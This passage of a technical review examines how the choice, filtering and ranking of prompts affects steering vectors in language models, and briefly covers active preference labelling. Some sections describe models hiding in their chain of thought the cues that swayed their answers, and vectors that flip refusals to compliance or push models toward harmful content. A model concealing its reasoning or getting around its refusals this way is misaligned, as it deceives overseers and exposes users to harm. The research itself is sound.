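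High agreement doesn't guarantee a good vector, though. Templates with an instruction produced much higher agreement than the plain template with only the letter, but they did not steer better. A likely reason is that every pair in such a training set contains the same two contrasting instructions, so every activation difference includes the effect of their wording. High agreement can therefore come from the shared wording rather than the behaviour.

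Braun's experiments show that rewording prompts around a fixed set of questions is unlikely to fix steering for a behaviour that steers badly. Braun goes further and concludes that better training data cannot fix unreliable steering, because the cause lies in how the model represents the behaviour. The experiments don't establish this, since they changed the template but never replaced the questions, and they covered one model and one kind of test. The test format also matched one of the seven templates, which may have favoured that template.

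### Random draws and the missing bias

Braun and colleagues also compared vectors built from different random draws of the training questions. With 5 to 30 questions, vectors from the same template varied so much that differences between templates could not be detected. With 200 to 500, vectors from the same template were nearly identical, with cosines above 0.99. In the thesis, most datasets needed about 100 questions to reach a cosine of 0.9 with a vector built from 500, and about 150 to reach 0.95. Those 500 included the smaller sample, which raises the agreement slightly.

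The figure of 0.99 shows only that the variance is low. The choice of prompts can still matter, because any bias is the same in every draw. The vectors can be almost identical to each other and still all be far from the deployment mean.

All the questions in these datasets offer two choices, for example, so resampling them can't show how different a vector built from plain requests would be. Resampling does help a developer decide when to stop collecting prompts of the same kind. If 250 questions already give a stable vector, another 250 from the same source will add very little, and the developer would do better to collect prompts from other sources.

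### Changing the text and the place of reading

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of the training material in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets: mentioning something ordinary such as cats or coffee, writing in a certain style, refusing to answer, or answering with nonsense. The test questions were open-ended and did not name the target, for instance what a good way to begin the day would be. A language model judged each answer, which counted as a success only if it showed the target and was still readable.

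They varied the source text and the readout. The source text was a prompt asking for the behaviour, that prompt with an answer showing it, or the answer alone. The readout was either the activation at the last token or the average activation over all tokens. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the three models and several methods of turning activations into a vector.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens | Mean of the two |
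|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 | 0.40 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 | 0.34 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.21 |
| Mean of the three | 0.31 | 0.32 | |

Success rises from 0.198 for the worst combination, answers alone averaged over tokens, to 0.476 for the best, prompts read at the last token. Switching from the average to the last token adds only 0.018 with answers alone, but 0.143 with prompts. Switching from answers alone to prompts adds 0.135 with the average and 0.260 with the last token. Because the effects of text and readout depend on each other, no single figure gives the contribution of either. The choice of readout makes almost no difference when averaged over the three texts, while the choice of text nearly doubles the success rate when averaged over the two readouts.

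In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues varied the text of prompts that end just before the target would appear, such as a conversation in which the model has started to say what it likes to settle down with before bed. Success averaged about 21% over the three models when three worked examples came before the unfinished answer, about 48% when an explicit instruction replaced the examples, and about 55% with both. Because the activations were always read at the last token, the difference comes from the text.

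Their explanation is that a good vector comes from activations read just before the model produces the behaviour. Activations read from an answer full of emoji partly reflect what the model has already written, even though the answer clearly shows the behaviour. This is hard to test with style, because a model partway through an emoji-heavy answer is also about to write more emoji. So they tested tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, which end once the model gives the answer. Vectors from activations read before the answer steered far better than vectors from activations averaged over text that already contained it.

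The incidental content of the prompts also mattered. In the usual contrast, the negative prompts had their own neutral instruction, examples and unfinished answer. Ye and colleagues instead removed the instruction and examples from each positive prompt, kept its final question and unfinished answer, and subtracted the resulting activations from those of the full prompt. For vectors made by averaging, this raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The closer match leaves less of each question's topic and wording in the vector.

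These results do not show that one source is best for every recipe. With difference of means, the recipe most steering work uses, prompts with answers averaged over tokens scored 0.786 on Gemma, prompts alone at the last token scored 0.767, and answers alone averaged over tokens scored 0.324. The low score for answers alone is therefore a more dependable finding than the small gap between the other two.

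The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When a different model, Gemma 3 27B, rescored the outputs, the success rate rose to between 0.59 and 0.69 for answers alone, and to between 0.80 and 0.88 for prompts alone at the last token. Prompts alone still did better on all three models, by about 0.2, but their success rate was now only about a third higher than that of answers alone. With the original judge, it was more than twice as high.

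### Why the two results differ

Braun and colleagues found that seven templates steer about equally well, while Ye and colleagues found large differences between sources. Much of this discrepancy is probably due to the tests. A two-choice question already contains both answers, so the vector only has to make one letter more likely than the other. In open generation, the vector has to make the model mention cats when asked how to begin the day, though nothing in the question suggests them. Many different directions might work on two-choice questions but fail in open generation.

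The two tests also score small effects differently. In the two-choice test, a logit shift of 0.3 adds to the average even if the model's choice doesn't change. In the open test, a shift too weak to produce a mention of cats doesn't count, and one so strong that the model writes only the word "cat" counts as a failure.

The two studies also set steering strength differently. Braun and colleagues used one layer throughout and mostly a multiplier of 1, so a vector's effect depended partly on its length. Ye and colleagues searched over layers and strengths and reported the best result for each source. This removes differences that come only from length, but picking the best of many results also inflates every source's score. They checked for this inflation by choosing the settings on one set of questions and testing on another. Vectors taken from prompts alone, at the last token, still beat those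 from averaged answers, by 0.198 on Llama, 0.287 on Qwen and 0.281 on Gemma.

The number of prompts may also have contributed. Ye and colleagues built each vector from 16 source prompts. Braun and colleagues found that random variation hides the differences between templates at sample sizes in this range. The thesis found that prompts with an instruction give a stable vector from as few as 10 pairs, while prompts without one need many more. Answers alone have no shared instruction, so some of their disadvantage could be noise that would average out over a few hundred answers.

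The open test also used vectors from a wider range of sources. The seven templates all contained the full question, and the researchers always read the activations at a single token, where the model was choosing an answer or had just received one. None of these setups resembled averaging the activations over every token of an answer shown without its question. If this reading is right, the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest, but nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same vectors.

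### Different vectors with the same effect

How can two vectors at nearly a right angle have the same average effect? Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small push, the change in the model's logits $o$ is approximately linear in the steering vector:

$$o(h + \lambda v) \approx o(h) + \lambda J(x)\,v$$

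Here $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations $h$ at the steered layer, for prompt $x$. If a nonzero vector $u$ satisfies $J(x)u = 0$, then $v$ and $v + u$ have the same effect under this approximation, however long $u$ is. We therefore cannot identify a unique steering vector from behaviour alone.

The matrix depends on the prompt, so a $u$ that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether equivalence holds when the topic or genre changes. They extracted vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, from one set of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They then compared each vector with a copy that had a random perpendicular vector added, using prompts like the originals, prompts about other topics and prompts in other genres.

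Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the difference between the two as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as equivalent. Most differences were small to moderate in all three settings, and changing the topic or genre caused no collapse. For truthfulness and agreeableness, however, $d$ reached about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers. That may be right, but if the classifiers are too noisy to confirm a difference, they can't confirm equivalence either.

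The outputs were not identical either. On Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length to the steering vector changed the logits about as much as steering itself had (40.9 against 43.7 for formality, and 118.2 against 113.1 for truthfulness). Replacing the steering vector with a random one changed them even more, which Venkatesh and Kurapath count as evidence for equivalence. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a larger change than adding one, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and this alone would explain most of the difference on Qwen.

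This work suggests that a low cosine between vectors from two training sets is not enough to show that they steer differently, so the cosines Braun and colleagues report are less alarming than they look. But a developer choosing prompts would need to know how vectors trained on different topics or genres compare, and the topic and genre tests only compare a vector with an altered copy of itself.

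### When the setting of use matters more

The strongest evidence that training prompts can matter little comes from research on whether models disclose what influenced their answers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. Models often pick the suggested answer without mentioning the cue in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The steering vector was meant to make them mention the cue.

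Steering worked reliably on only one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, where its effect varied widely with the questions. Steering raised the share of answers that acknowledged the professor's remark by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, by 10 on BBH, which tests reasoning, and by 6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The uncertainty range for the GPQA figure includes zero.

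Nguyen and colleagues then trained vectors in one setting and applied them in another, using four kinds of cue on GPQA and the professor cue on all three benchmarks. Across all three models, a transferred vector's effect depended more on the setting where they applied it than on the setting where they trained it. Its effect had a correlation of 0.87 across cues and 0.97 across benchmarks with the effect of the vector trained in the new setting, but only 0.11 and 0.22 with its own effect in its training setting. On Gemma 3 12B, a single vector trained on all three benchmarks raised acknowledgment across them by 15 points, about the same as the 14-point average for the three separate vectors on their own benchmarks.

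The high correlations partly reflect shared noise, because the transferred vector and the local one were measured on the same questions and against the same unsteered answers. When the researchers measured the two vectors on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across benchmarks, though some of that drop comes from the smaller samples. The researchers also chose the layer separately for each training setting, so changing the setting usually changed the layer too.

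How the vector was built mattered as little as the setting. Vectors built from the model's own answers, from templated answers and by two kinds of optimisation all raised acknowledgment on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. The researchers compared the vectors' directions in only one setting, where the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the others.

Since such different vectors have the same effect, any vector of that size might have it too. The experiments that Nguyen and colleagues list do not include a random vector as a control. Some evidence suggests that the effect is more than a random disturbance. On MMLU, the vector trained on the model's own answers to that benchmark caused 29% of answers to start mentioning the cue and only 3% to stop. But a vector that only made the model discuss the prompt at greater length could produce the same pattern.

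### Vectors from a single example

Even if the training setting matters little, a single example would be a poor basis for a difference-of-means vector. Braun found that individual activation differences are about twice as long as their average in the datasets that are easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. The average projection of the individual differences onto their mean equals the length of the mean. A typical difference therefore has a cosine of about 0.5 with the steering vector in the easiest datasets and less than 0.25 in the hardest, so most of its length is specific to its prompt.

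Optimisation instead uses gradient descent to adjust the vector until the steered model is likely to write a target text, without averaging any activations. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) developed a version that needs only one training example. Details of the prompt influence the vector only if they help produce the target, but a vector trained on a single prompt can easily come to rely on them.

Nguyen and colleagues used this method with about 283 target completions for each setting instead of a single example. In one variant, all the completions were the same sentence, which stated an intention to consider the hints in the problem. This variant worked about as well as one whose completions mentioned the specific cue. This suggests that the target text does not need to be varied or specific, but it does not show whether one prompt would have been enough.

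### Which changes of prompt matter

Once the training set has a few hundred questions, drawing a new random sample from the same pool barely changes the steering vector. Rewording the template around those questions can turn the vector by a large angle. This has little effect on average results in two-choice tests, but a considerable effect on which prompts steering works well on. The template therefore matters more to someone who needs steering to work on a particular kind of request than to someone comparing averages.

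What the model is doing when the developer reads its activations matters much more, at least for open-ended writing. Activations from a prompt that asks for the behaviour reflect the model preparing to produce it, while those from a finished answer mostly reflect the result. Anyone who collects examples by searching for text that clearly shows the behaviour may therefore be choosing the least useful ones, even if their topics exactly match those in deployment.

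Prompt changes that alter the model's unsteered behaviour also deserve more caution than rewording that leaves it alone. Tan and colleagues found that vectors diverge as unsteered behaviour diverges, although the relationship was weak for the success of steering itself. This is awkward because developers use steering to get behaviour that a model does not normally show.

The evidence is least certain for changes in the prompts' subject. The transfer between benchmarks suggests that such changes can be harmless, but the effect was reliable in only one model and concerned one behaviour. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues each used a single set of questions per behaviour, so they could not compare different selections of questions. That comparison matters most when a developer has filtered or ranked the questions, because the selection criterion may be related to the activation differences.

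## What happens when prompts for steering are filtered or ranked automatically?

When a developer has more candidate prompts than a steering vector needs, a program can choose among them. It might keep the responses that a judge model scores as showing the trait, sort questions by whether the model answered them correctly, take the two ends of a severity scale, or rank examples by how likely they are to come from the model's training data. All four rules use information related to the behaviour, so an example's chance of being selected may well be correlated with its activation difference, and that correlation shifts the mean. Of the studies described here, only the one on training data compares its selected examples with random draws from the same pool.

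### Keeping responses that show the trait

Persona vectors are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) follows an automatic method for building them that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Each trait has 20 training questions and ten instructions, five to show the trait and five to show its opposite. Combining every instruction with every question gives 100 positive and 100 negative prompts, and sampling ten responses to each prompt gives 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples.

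One judge then scores how strongly each response shows the trait, and another scores how coherent it is. Heyman and Vandeputte discard responses with a coherence score below 0.5, positive examples with a trait score below 0.5, and negative examples with a trait score above 0.5. Models sometimes ignore an instruction to be sycophantic, and the trait filter keeps the resulting blunt answers out of the positive examples.

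This filter over-represents questions on which the model follows the instruction more often. Suppose a model told to be sycophantic flatters nine times in ten when a user shares a poem, but only twice in ten when a user states a false belief about medicine. If both prompts start with the same number of responses, the poem has 4.5 times the weight of the medical belief after filtering. If the instruction works nearly every time on every question, the filter removes few responses and can't shift the mean by much.

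The paper's main comparisons are between steering methods, so they do not show whether the filter helped. The judges that filter the training responses also grade the steered model. If a judge scored exclamation marks as sycophancy, the filter would favour responses containing them, and a vector that produced more exclamation marks would get a higher grade.

### Sorting questions by whether the model was right

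In *Painless Activation Steering*, Cui and Chen (2025) run the model on multiple-choice questions with known answers and use its successes and failures to build the vector in three ways. They write no contrasting prompts.

One version uses the questions with all their options. The positive examples are questions the model answered correctly, and the negative examples are questions it got wrong. Since these are different questions, the subtraction can't cancel out their topics. A model that does well on animals and badly on capital cities would produce a vector that partly represents "animals rather than capitals". Even with varied topics, the vector would contain whatever distinguishes easy questions from hard ones. A second version shows only the option the model picked, but it still compares different questions.

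The third version uses only the questions the model got wrong. If it answered that the capital of France is London, the positive example is the question followed by "Paris" and the negative example is the same question followed by "London". The topic now cancels, but questions the model can already answer contribute nothing.

Correctness is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. A model that knows the answers to 60% of three-option questions and guesses at random on the rest will get about 73% right, and about 18% of those correct answers will be guesses.

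Cui and Chen tested three open models on 15 tasks about social bias, moral judgement, truthfulness and sycophancy. All three versions improved accuracy on every task. On three further tests of knowledge and reasoning, one model improved, but the other two showed little or no consistent gain. The version that used only wrong answers did best on bias, and the version that used full questions did best on morality. Failing to cancel the topic therefore did little harm, at least on test questions from the same datasets.

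To see whether the gains depended on the multiple-choice format, Cui and Chen removed the options from the ten bias tasks and had GPT-4o grade the free-form answers. Accuracy was lower than with options, but the steering vectors still improved it on all ten tasks.

The vectors had little effect on MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, except the ones for sycophancy and truthfulness, which lowered average accuracy by 21 and 13 percentage points. The search for the best settings had led to very high steering strengths for these two vectors. When Cui and Chen capped the strength, the average drop shrank to 9%, so strength was at least part of the cause. A vector tuned on one kind of question can still lower accuracy on other kinds, and Cui and Chen recommend turning it off when the model is doing other tasks.

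### Taking the two ends of a severity scale

PKU-SafeRLHF is a dataset of prompts and responses, with each response rated for harm from 0 (safe) to 3 (most severe). *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) built an "unsafe" vector using level 3 as the positive examples and level 0 as the negative ones, leaving out levels 1 and 2.

Dropping the middle severity levels can change the vector's direction as well as its length, because topics differ in how severe they tend to be. Responses about explosives will reach level 3 more often than responses about petty rudeness, so the extreme group over-represents explosives, and the vector turns towards them. If activations changed steadily with severity alone, dropping the middle levels would only lengthen the vector, which a smaller multiplier can correct.

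Hiramatsu and colleagues examined what such vectors contain by steering Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions, at two layers each, and having a judge model identify what changed in the answers. They found that the vector for Qwen at the earlier layer narrowly represented cyberattacks. The concepts it introduced were much more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.504, compared with 0.155 to 0.241 for the other three vectors. They also broke the vectors down into components, which included hacking, explosives, human trafficking and disinformation.

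Some components related to declining requests, for example by calling them illegal, which is surprising because the positive examples were the most harmful responses in the dataset. Perhaps a safety-trained model begins to generate an objection internally as it processes harmful text, so clear examples of a behaviour produce activations that partly reflect its opposite. In three of the four combinations of model and layer, the "unsafe" vector did not make the model more compliant with harmful requests.

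The study does not include a vector built from all severity levels, so it can't show that using the extremes made the Qwen vector narrow. The same dataset gave much broader vectors in the other three cases, so the model and the layer must also matter.

### Examples from the model's own training data

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) propose that the best examples for steering a model are those that shaped its behaviour during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They study refusal, where fine-tuning data often contain both requests that the assistant declines (the refusal pole) and requests that it answers (the compliance pole). They call the difference between the two poles' mean activations the genesis vector.

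Their first proposition gives conditions under which this vector is the best one. Suppose the activations of the fine-tuning examples form a cloud that is symmetric about its axes, like an ellipsoid, and a flat boundary perpendicular to one axis separates the two poles. Within each pole, deviations from that axis average to zero, so both means lie on the axis. The vector between the means is therefore perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction that crosses it with the shortest push.

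The proof does not require the model to have seen the examples in training. Any dataset with this geometry would give a vector perpendicular to its own boundary. The claim that fine-tuning data are special depends on the assumption that they fit this geometry better than other data and that their boundary determines the model's behaviour.

Bodin and colleagues tested the idea on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public, and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose data Meta has not published, as a control. Both models are built on Llama 3.1 8B. Three of the seven safety datasets in the test, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot, are part of Tülu's data. The other four are HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, Do-Not-Answer and the rows of CoCoNot that Tülu's developers left out. Each dataset supplied 128 refusal and 128 compliance examples.

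They measured steerability in both directions, counting how many refusals changed to answers on benchmarks of harmful requests and how many answers changed to refusals on benchmarks of harmless ones. They excluded prompts on which the unsteered model already showed the target behaviour. A prompt counted as flipped if any of the tested steering strengths produced the target behaviour in readable text. The score averages the two directions, so a vector that works in only one can't score above 0.5.

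On Tülu, the three datasets from its training data scored between 0.924 and 0.990, and the other four between 0.730 and 0.977. The training datasets scored about 0.066 higher on average. On Llama, which has no known connection to any of the seven, the same three datasets had a larger advantage of 0.090, so they may be good material for steering refusal in any model.

Much of the advantage also comes from the low score of one dataset in the other group, Do-Not-Answer. Without it, the gap on Tülu falls to about 0.012. The two parts of CoCoNot are a closer comparison, because their refusals come from the same source and only one part was in Tülu's training data. That part scored 0.924, and the other scored 0.928.

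CoCoNot also provides the clearest evidence against the idea. Its compliance pole usually comes from examples outside Tülu's training data. When Bodin and colleagues took both poles from the training data instead, the score on Tülu dropped from 0.924 to 0.658. If training on the examples were what mattered, the score should have been at least as high.

### How ranking could reduce bias

Most developers of open models do not publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues use membership inference, which privacy researchers developed to estimate whether a given example was in a model's training set. Most membership inference methods rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on. To build a steering vector, a developer scores every example in a pool and uses only the highest-scoring ones from each pole.

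The second proposition concerns the mean of one pole. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the pool comes from the training data, with mean activation $\mu_P$, and that the remaining examples have mean $\mu_P + \mu_\varepsilon$. The rule keeps a fraction $t$ of the training examples and a fraction $f$ of the others. As an estimate of $\mu_P$, the mean of the whole pool has a bias of $(1-\pi)\mu_\varepsilon$, and the mean of the selected examples has a bias of

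$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}\;\mu_\varepsilon$$

The fraction is the share of selected examples that are outside examples. If the rule keeps training examples at a higher rate than outside examples, the fraction falls and so does the bias.

In the paper's example, half the pool comes from the training data, and the rule keeps 80% of the training examples and 10% of the outside examples. It would select 400 training examples and 50 outside examples from a pool of 1,000. The share of outside examples falls from 50% to 11.1%, so the bias falls to 22.2% of what it was.

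This result assumes that selection does not change the mean within either group. The 400 training examples must have the same mean activation as the 500 they came from, and the 50 outside examples must have the same mean activation as the group they came from. If selection shifts both groups by some amount $\delta$, all of $\delta$ is added to the bias. In the example, a shift in the same direction as $\mu_\varepsilon$ and 39% as long would cancel the entire gain.

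The steering vector is the difference between the means of the two poles, so its bias shrinks by the same factor only if $\pi$, $t$ and $f$ are the same for refusals and compliances. Suppose outside examples have the same offset $\mu_\varepsilon$ in both poles, for example because they are written in a different style. In an unfiltered pool, the two biases cancel in the subtraction. If the rule then works well on refusals but not at all on compliances, filtering introduces a bias of $0.39\,\mu_\varepsilon$ into the vector.

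### What ranking did to the vectors

Bodin and colleagues pooled the seven datasets and selected the 128 highest-ranked and the 128 lowest-ranked examples in each pole. That is between 2% and 3% of the pool, which is much stricter than a judge's threshold is likely to be. They tested three individual scores and a consensus, the average rank over all their scores. "Gap" measures how much less likely the response's words are than the words the model would have chosen. "Min-K%++" is based on the least likely fifth of the words, after adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each point. "Twin" compares Tülu with a copy trained without the safety data, so it exists only for Tülu.

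| Score | Tülu, top-ranked | Tülu, bottom-ranked | Llama, top-ranked | Llama, bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.979 | 0.973 | 0.885 | 0.937 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.974 | 0.941 | 0.489 | 0.915 |
| Consensus | 0.979 | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.933 |
| Twin | 0.974 | 0.954 | – | – |

For comparison, ten random draws of the same size averaged 0.966 on Tülu (range 0.949 to 0.981) and 0.943 on Llama (range 0.929 to 0.965).

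On Tülu, the top-ranked examples beat the bottom-ranked ones for every score, and they beat the average random draw by about 0.01. But one of the ten random draws did better than every ranked set. Even the largest gain, from a comparison that matched results prompt by prompt, had a 95% interval that included zero (−0.001 to 0.029). Random draws were already within 0.034 of a perfect score, which left little room for ranking to show a benefit.

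On Llama, ranking the prompts made steering worse. Every top-ranked set scored below the worst random draw and below the bottom-ranked set ranked by the same criterion. With the Min-K%++ set, 41% of prompts produced degenerate text before they flipped, compared with 4% for random draws.

Part of the problem was that the refusals and compliances no longer came from the same mix of sources. In the Min-K%++ set for Llama, WildJailbreak supplied 29 of the 128 refusals but 74 of the 128 compliances, while CoCoNot supplied 41 refusals and only 5 compliances. The vector therefore captured differences between WildJailbreak and CoCoNot as well as between compliance and refusal. Its cosine with the vector from the whole pool was 0.646, compared with 0.972 for random draws. The angle alone can't explain the failure to steer, though, because some selections on Tülu had cosines as low as 0.814 and worked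 as well as random ones.

Bodin and colleagues then tested their second proposition's assumption that selection preserves the mean within each of its two groups. Within each dataset, they built one vector from the top-ranked third of each pole and another from the bottom-ranked third. Each pole lies entirely inside or entirely outside Tülu's training data, so a shift in a pole's mean is a shift within one of the two groups. Vectors from random thirds had a cosine of about 0.99 with the full-dataset vector. Vectors from thirds selected by a score had average cosines between 0.886 and 0.983 on Tülu and between 0.851 and 0.968 on Llama, so selection had not preserved the means.

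The shifts also differed between the poles. With Min-K%++ on Llama, the top-ranked refusals lay 1.53 standard deviations closer to the compliance side than the bottom-ranked refusals, while the same comparison among compliances gave a difference of only 0.10. The score was therefore correlated with position along the direction that the vector is meant to estimate, much more strongly among refusals than among compliances. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that this is the selection bias their proposition assumes is absent.

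### Length, style and source

The membership scores may reflect features of the text, such as response length, rather than membership. Their accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen outside example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For refusals, the scores reached between 0.848 and 0.970 on Tülu, but they also reached between 0.662 and 0.878 on Llama, which is not known to have trained on any of these examples. Response length alone, which requires no model, reached 0.813.

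Four surface features together reached an accuracy of 0.876: prompt length, response length, how compressible the response is, and whether it opens with a refusal. After Bodin and colleagues removed the part of each score that these features explain, the scores' accuracy fell to between 0.696 and 0.817 on Tülu and between 0.398 and 0.659 on Llama. The scores therefore contain some information from Tülu's training beyond these features, though that information could still be about where an example came from. Within WildGuardMix, where training examples and others share a source and the same model wrote the responses, accuracy was between 0.516 and 0.540, close to guessing.

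Ranking by these scores thus mostly favours responses that sound like the model, which are not necessarily better for steering. The refusals in HH-RLHF come from an older assistant and fall more than one standard deviation below average on most of Tülu's scores, so a membership filter would discard most of them. Yet the vector from HH-RLHF scored 0.977 on Tülu, second only to the vector from WildGuardMix.

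These confounds matter more because they affect the two poles unequally. Refusals tend to be short and to open with similar phrases, while compliant answers vary with the request. Favoring a certain length therefore selects different content in each pole, and the subtraction leaves that difference in the vector.

### Does filtering give a better contrast?

One argument for filtering is that it removes mislabelled examples. Bodin and colleagues assigned each prompt to a pole by the answer in the dataset, which isn't always how the model would respond. Among WildGuardMix prompts labelled as refusals and ranked by a length-controlled version of the twin score, Tülu refused 91% of the top 128 and 80% of the bottom 128. The labels of the top-ranked prompts therefore matched the model's behaviour more often.

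However, a difference of means is surprisingly tolerant of wrong labels. Suppose a share $q$ of the refusal pole are really compliances, with the same average activation as the other compliances. If $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the true means of the two poles, the vector becomes

$$(1-q)\mu^{+} + q\mu^{-} - \mu^{-} = (1-q)(\mu^{+} - \mu^{-})$$

The wrong labels shorten the vector without changing its direction. Reducing $q$ from 0.20 to 0.09 would lengthen the vector by about 14%, but a larger multiplier could have the same effect. Bodin and colleagues rescaled all their vectors to the same length, so this benefit would have disappeared in their test.

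Filtering helps more when the wrong examples share another trait. If a model refuses to play an evil character, its refusals are included among the positive examples of evil and add a refusal component to the vector. Removing them corrects the vector's direction as well as its length, so a judge's filter is easier to justify for persona vectors than a membership ranking is for refusal. A direct test would compare filtered and unfiltered responses to the same questions.

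Some rankings also gave a cleaner contrast, with the two poles further apart relative to the spread within them, but the results give no sign that this improves steering. On Tülu, selecting by a score that adjusts for compressibility raised the separation from 3.29 to 3.57 standard deviations, although Bodin and colleagues did not steer with that selection. On Llama, the bottom-ranked third by Min-K%++ had a separation of 3.41, compared with 2.75 for the full datasets, yet the bottom-ranked set by the same score steered slightly worse than all ten random draws. These separation and steering results are not strictly comparable, because the separation figures come from thirds of single datasets and the steering results come from the pooled examples.

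All of this evidence concerns refusal in two closely related models. It shows that automatic ranking can do serious damage, and that the damage depends on which model does the scoring. Another score might still help, particularly for a behaviour that random prompts steer less well than refusal. A developer could also avoid the imbalance between sources by selecting matched pairs instead of ranking each pole separately. Cui and Chen's method does this automatically when it uses only wrong answers, because each question then appears on both sides.

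### Writing the input by optimisation

A program can also search for new text that has the desired effect on the activations, instead of choosing among existing prompts. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) does this for answering in German. The method starts from an ordinary steering vector, built from German and English versions of instructions and answers. It then changes a string of 20 tokens at the end of the user's prompt, one token at a time, until the activations just before the answer resemble those that the vector would produce. The resulting string is usually unreadable.

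Akar measured whether the strings work on ordinary prompts. For each of three small models, the program optimised a single string on 20 English instructions, and Akar tested it on 30 new ones from the same dataset. The share of answers in German was lower on the new prompts than on the training prompts for Gemma 2 2B (73% versus 90%) and Qwen3 1.7B (80% versus 95%), but slightly higher for Llama 3.2 3B (97% versus 95%). Two of the three strings therefore lost some of their effect even on new prompts of the same kind.

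Akar also turned strings back into steering vectors by subtracting the activations without the string from those with it. This time, each of 30 prompts had its own string. On Gemma, at the higher of two strengths, the average of the 30 recovered vectors produced German answers on 80% of the prompts, compared with 63% when each prompt used its own vector. Averaging probably removed effects specific to individual strings. Akar tested these vectors only on the prompts they came from, so we don't know whether they transfer to new prompts.

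The search needs an existing steering vector as its target, so these experiments do not show that optimisation can replace the choice of prompts. If the German and English examples behind that vector were unrepresentative, the optimised string would reproduce the vector's skew.

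## What happens when preference prompts are chosen for difficulty or disagreement?

Preference labels cost money because someone has to compare two responses, and on specialised topics that person has to be an expert. A developer with 60,000 prompts and a budget for 6,000 labels has to choose which prompts to label. Even when the labels already exist, many pairs teach the model little. If every response to a prompt is about equally good, the label hardly matters. If the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, training on that pair with DPO barely changes the model.

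Developers often select prompts for difficulty or disagreement, which makes the training set different from what users send. A flexible enough model could still learn the right answers, but only for the kinds of prompt that remain in the set. Researchers disagree about which prompts to keep, and they have seldom tested a model on the kinds they dropped.

### Spending labels where the model is uncertain

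The simplest policy is to draw prompts at random. In an early argument against it, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that it can leave an error that does not shrink with more labels, as long as there are far fewer labels than prompts.

Their example has $N$ prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with weights $\theta$. The reward gap is $z \cdot \theta$, where $z$ is the better response's features minus the worse one's. Every prompt but one has $z = (1, 0)$, and the remaining one has $z = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The true weights are $\theta^* = \alpha(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, so the reward gap is $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

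If the random draw misses the odd prompt and every label is correct, the data contain evidence about only the first feature. The best-fitting weights of length $\alpha$ or less are then $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights rank the responses to the common prompts correctly but give the odd prompt a gap of $-\alpha/2$, so the model picks the worse response there.

Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the failure then occurs with probability at least 98% and lowers the reward on the odd prompt by about 9.2 units. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The theorem concerns the worst prompt in the pool, so it matters much more to a developer who must avoid even a single bad failure than to one who cares about the average request.

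Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, requests each new label for the prompt and pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain, given the labels so far. In the example, it would reach the odd prompt by the second label, and one correct label of each kind would recover $\theta^*$ exactly. Das and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of labels. This guarantee covers unlabelled prompts, but its main version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The method also did better than random sampling in experiments with two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B.

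Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, drop the assumption of known features and measure uncertainty with the language model itself. Their rule picks the prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{g^{\top} V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

$r_\theta$ is the reward that DPO computes from the model, and $\nabla r_\theta$ measures how strongly each parameter affects it. The matrix $V$ is the sum of $g g^{\top}$ over the pairs already labelled, so the rule gives less weight to directions those pairs cover. It therefore favours pairs unlike those already in the training set.

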